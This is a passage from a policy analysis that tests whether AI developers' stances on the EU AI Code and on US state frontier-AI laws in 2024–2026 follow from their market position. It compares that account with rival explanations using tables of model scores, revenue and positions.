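| OpenAI | Full | Asked for an exemption without naming the bill | $10 billion (June) | 700 million a week | o3, 147.1; then GPT-5, 150.0 |
| xAI | Part | No public position | Not published | Not published | Grok 4, 147.1 |
| Google | Full | No public position | Not separable | 450 million a month | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.2 |
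| Anthropic | Full | Support | Over $5 billion (August) | Not published | Claude Opus 4, 143.1; then Opus 4.1, 144.3 |
| Mistral | Full | No known position | Not published | Not published | Mistral Medium 3, 135.3 |
| Meta | Refused | Qualified approval | Not separable | 1 billion a month | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 |
| Microsoft | Full | No public position | Not separable | Not comparable | Relied mainly on OpenAI's models |
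| Amazon | Full | No public position | Not separable | Not comparable | Sold other companies' models beside its own |

The six companies with their own leading models can be paired in 15 ways. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral all signed the whole Code, so the companies in six of those pairs took the same position on it, which leaves nine pairs.

| Pairs | By best model | By total company revenue |
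|---|---|---|
| Meta against OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI | 5 fit | Google fits; the other 4 miss |
| xAI against OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral | OpenAI tied; the other 3 miss | Google and OpenAI fit; Mistral misses; Anthropic unclear |
| **Total for six companies** | **5 fit, 3 miss, 1 tied** | **3 fit, 5 miss, 1 unclear** |
| **Total with Microsoft and Amazon added** | Not comparable | **7 fit, 5 miss, 1 unclear** |

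The revenue column counts X's sales as part of xAI's, as SB 53 would. This makes xAI larger than Mistral, but it is unclear whether xAI is larger than Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon both earn more than Meta or xAI, and both signed the whole EU Code, so adding them creates four more pairs that fit the prediction. With that addition alone, the prediction holds in most pairs instead of failing in most.

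When the companies are compared by capability, all five pairs that fit involve Meta. In July 2025 its best model was 14 points behind o3 and Grok 4, or about a year of progress. This gives only weak support to the capture argument that Meta refused the Code because it had fallen behind and was least able to take on new burdens, since a refuser picked at random from the six companies would have the weakest model one time in six. Mistral was only about 2 points ahead of Meta and had far less money, yet it was the first of the six to say it would sign.

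xAI is a problem for the capture account in the other direction. It had a model as good as any competitor's and still rejected two of the three chapters. Its decision followed the subject of each chapter, and its rank can't explain that.

Signing the EU Code also added much less to these companies' obligations than a new law would have, since the AI Act's duties applied anyway. SB 53 is a better test of whether their stances lined up with their market position. When Anthropic became the only one of these companies to endorse the bill, its best model ranked fourth among the six developers, nearly 6 points behind GPT-5. OpenAI, which had the top-ranked model and about twice Anthropic's revenue, asked California to exempt it from most of the bill.

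### Positions on later state laws

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the largest known AI revenue, have since backed the same state laws. Google, Meta and xAI seem not to have publicly endorsed any of them. Of the evidence on who supports regulation, this comes closest to what protective capture predicts, although what the two companies supported, and when, weakens that evidence.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December with amendments she had negotiated with the sponsors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. She had first proposed a complete rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislative leaders won back some of what she wanted to remove.

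OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, according to IAPP, which said that alignment with California might spare large developers some of the burden of complying with differing state laws. By then the act required little that SB 53 did not, so their support is weak evidence of how they would have responded to the stricter version the legislature passed in June.

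The RAISE Act's sponsors had tried to use the Code against the bill's opponents. In August 2025, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, argued that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had shown the bill was feasible by volunteering to follow Europe's rules. He was right that a company already writing a safety framework for the EU could reuse much of it in New York. But a company can reasonably accept one set of rules and object to another, particularly if the second brings different penalties and a different regulator.

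Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, largely tracks the California and New York laws but also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to mandate such audits. California's legislature had deleted a similar requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier.

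WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315, and that OpenAI again cited its wish for a national standard. Anthropic claims to have been the first laboratory to support the bill. The House passed it unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026), so probably neither company's support was decisive.

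Before OpenAI backed SB 315, it supported another Illinois bill earlier in 2026, SB 3444, which would have let AI companies avoid liability for catastrophic harm. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was very weak and unlikely to pass. SB 3444 didn't cover children's safety, while a competing bill, SB 3261, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

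Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. This is hard to accept in full, because the shield was the most important thing the bill offered. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is good evidence that capture aimed at weakening regulation was a motive in early 2026. Its later support for compulsory audits is evidence against that motive, or at least that the company had decided it could not get the weaker bill.

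California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, cost developers much less than SB 315. SB 813 sets up a framework for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls it voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. Auditors can't check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the past 12 months.

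Neither law requires developers to get an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes, and an audit may help a company defend itself in court. Anthropic endorsed the two bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them after both had passed the legislature, only hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. Endorsing a bill that late, when it mostly regulates others, shows very little about a company's motives.

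Nine days later, Newsom issued an order that raised the possibility of outside assessors inside frontier companies and a state-verified "kill switch". Those measures would cost the companies far more, and the companies' endorsements of the two bills don't cover them.

The laws that bind developers put the heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so OpenAI and Anthropic supported duties that apply to themselves, Google, Meta and xAI, not to startups. An annual audit is unlikely to burden Google more than it burdens Anthropic.

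### Whether positions moved with rank

Comparing each company with its own past avoids some of the problems of comparing different companies. If protective capture explains a company's positions, the company should become more supportive of regulation as its market position improves and less supportive as that position weakens.

Anthropic fits this prediction best. Its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion in early 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. Over roughly the same period, it went from cautiously approving of SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53, then to supporting compulsory audits and calling for mandatory testing before release.

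However, Anthropic leaned towards SB 1047, which included liability and a ban on dangerous releases, when its revenue was under $1 billion, so its willingness to accept a costly law didn't begin with its growth. Its capability rank also fell between the two California bills, while its support strengthened. Its best model was about level with the leaders in August 2024 but about five months behind GPT-5 when it endorsed SB 53. It was level again by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3.

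The danger that Anthropic says it worries about also grew as its models improved. A company that sincerely believed its own warnings or one that wanted to protect a growing business would have asked for stricter rules over these two years, so Anthropic's history is not enough to tell the two motives apart.

OpenAI's support for regulation increased as it lost first place in revenue, the opposite of what regulatory capture would predict. It had a large revenue lead when it opposed SB 1047. By August 2026 it was asking for stricter state and federal rules, and The Business Times put its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion, well below the figure reported for Anthropic. The change probably has little to do with OpenAI being better able to bear compliance costs. Its revenue had grown about twelvefold, but those costs would have been a tiny share of its revenue even in 2024.

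Meta's attitude to binding rules changed little despite large changes in its rank. It opposed SB 1047 when Llama 3.1 was within about a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and refused to sign the Code a year later, when its models were far behind. In April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6, about 3 points below OpenAI's best model, and Meta still didn't sign.

xAI became less supportive as its models improved. Musk backed a strict law in 2024, but by the time Grok 4 had tied for the best score on the index, xAI was rejecting two chapters of the Code, and it then said nothing in public about SB 53. Google had the best model for about two weeks in spring 2025, between the releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and took no public position on SB 53 either.

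So one company out of five moved as protective capture predicts. But each decision was about a different law, which weakens this comparison. OpenAI might have opposed SB 1047 again in 2026 if Wiener had reintroduced it unchanged.

### How the rival explanations do on the same cases

| Explanation | Cases it explains | Cases it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Already had a safety framework | Anthropic on SB 1047; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the Code | OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 with frameworks in place; Musk supported it when xAI had none; Meta refused the Code despite having one |
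| Open-weight models | Meta on SB 1047, and perhaps on the Code | OpenAI and Google on SB 1047; Mistral signed the Code |
| Copyright exposure | xAI's refusal of the copyright chapter | Every position on the California bills; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the copyright chapter |
| Belief about catastrophic risk | Anthropic throughout; Musk on SB 1047; OpenAI in mid-2026 | OpenAI and Google on SB 1047; xAI's silence on SB 53 |
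| Preference for federal rules | OpenAI on SB 1047 and SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 with the same preference; the Code |
| Incidents | OpenAI's request to tighten SB 53 in August 2026 | Every earlier position, including OpenAI's support for SB 315 |
| Strictness of the rule | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 and not SB 53; OpenAI on the amended RAISE Act | Anthropic and Musk on SB 1047; OpenAI and Anthropic on SB 315 |

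Having a safety framework makes rules easier to follow, and it seems to have been close to a requirement for supporting them comfortably. But it clearly wasn't enough to produce support. Google published its framework in May 2024 and opposed SB 1047 a month later. Meta published one in February 2025 and refused to sign the Code that July.

Mistral's signature is slightly weaker evidence against the open-weight explanation than it seems. Its best model in July 2025, Mistral Medium 3, was not open-weight, so there was no open release of it for the Code's safety chapter to restrict. The AI Alliance, which Meta helped launch, also told New York's legislative leaders that the RAISE Act would effectively block the release of frontier open-source models in the state. The similarity to the case against SB 1047 suggests a lasting objection, at least among groups that promote open models.

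The 2024 split over SB 1047 is the clearest case where beliefs about AI risk fail to explain the companies' positions. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A year later their companies took different sides on the bill. People who share a fear can disagree about the remedy, so the fear alone doesn't predict anyone's position. Beliefs about risk explain Meta's position better, since its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, openly dismissed such warnings.

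A preference for federal rules has the same problem, because Anthropic shared that preference when it endorsed SB 53. The companies differed in how long they were willing to wait for Congress, and OpenAI waited longer. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes its campaign for matching state laws as a backup plan, adopted after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation had stalled. This explains OpenAI's change in 2026 fairly well without reference to its rivals' costs, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI accepted audits in Illinois, which surprised even its critic Nathan Calvin.

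The Hugging Face break-in can't explain the audits either, since OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 before the company disclosed the incident.

The strictness of the rule explains more cases than market position does. Three large developers fought the strictest bill, none registered opposition to the lighter SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act once New York had agreed to soften it. Strictness doesn't explain the positions Anthropic and Musk took in 2024, or SB 315, where two companies accepted more than they had to. Both companies were far richer in 2026 than in 2024, so an audit may no longer have counted as strict for them. But without their own estimates of what the audits would cost, this is a guess made to save the explanation, and similar guesses shouldn't count in favor of the capture account either.
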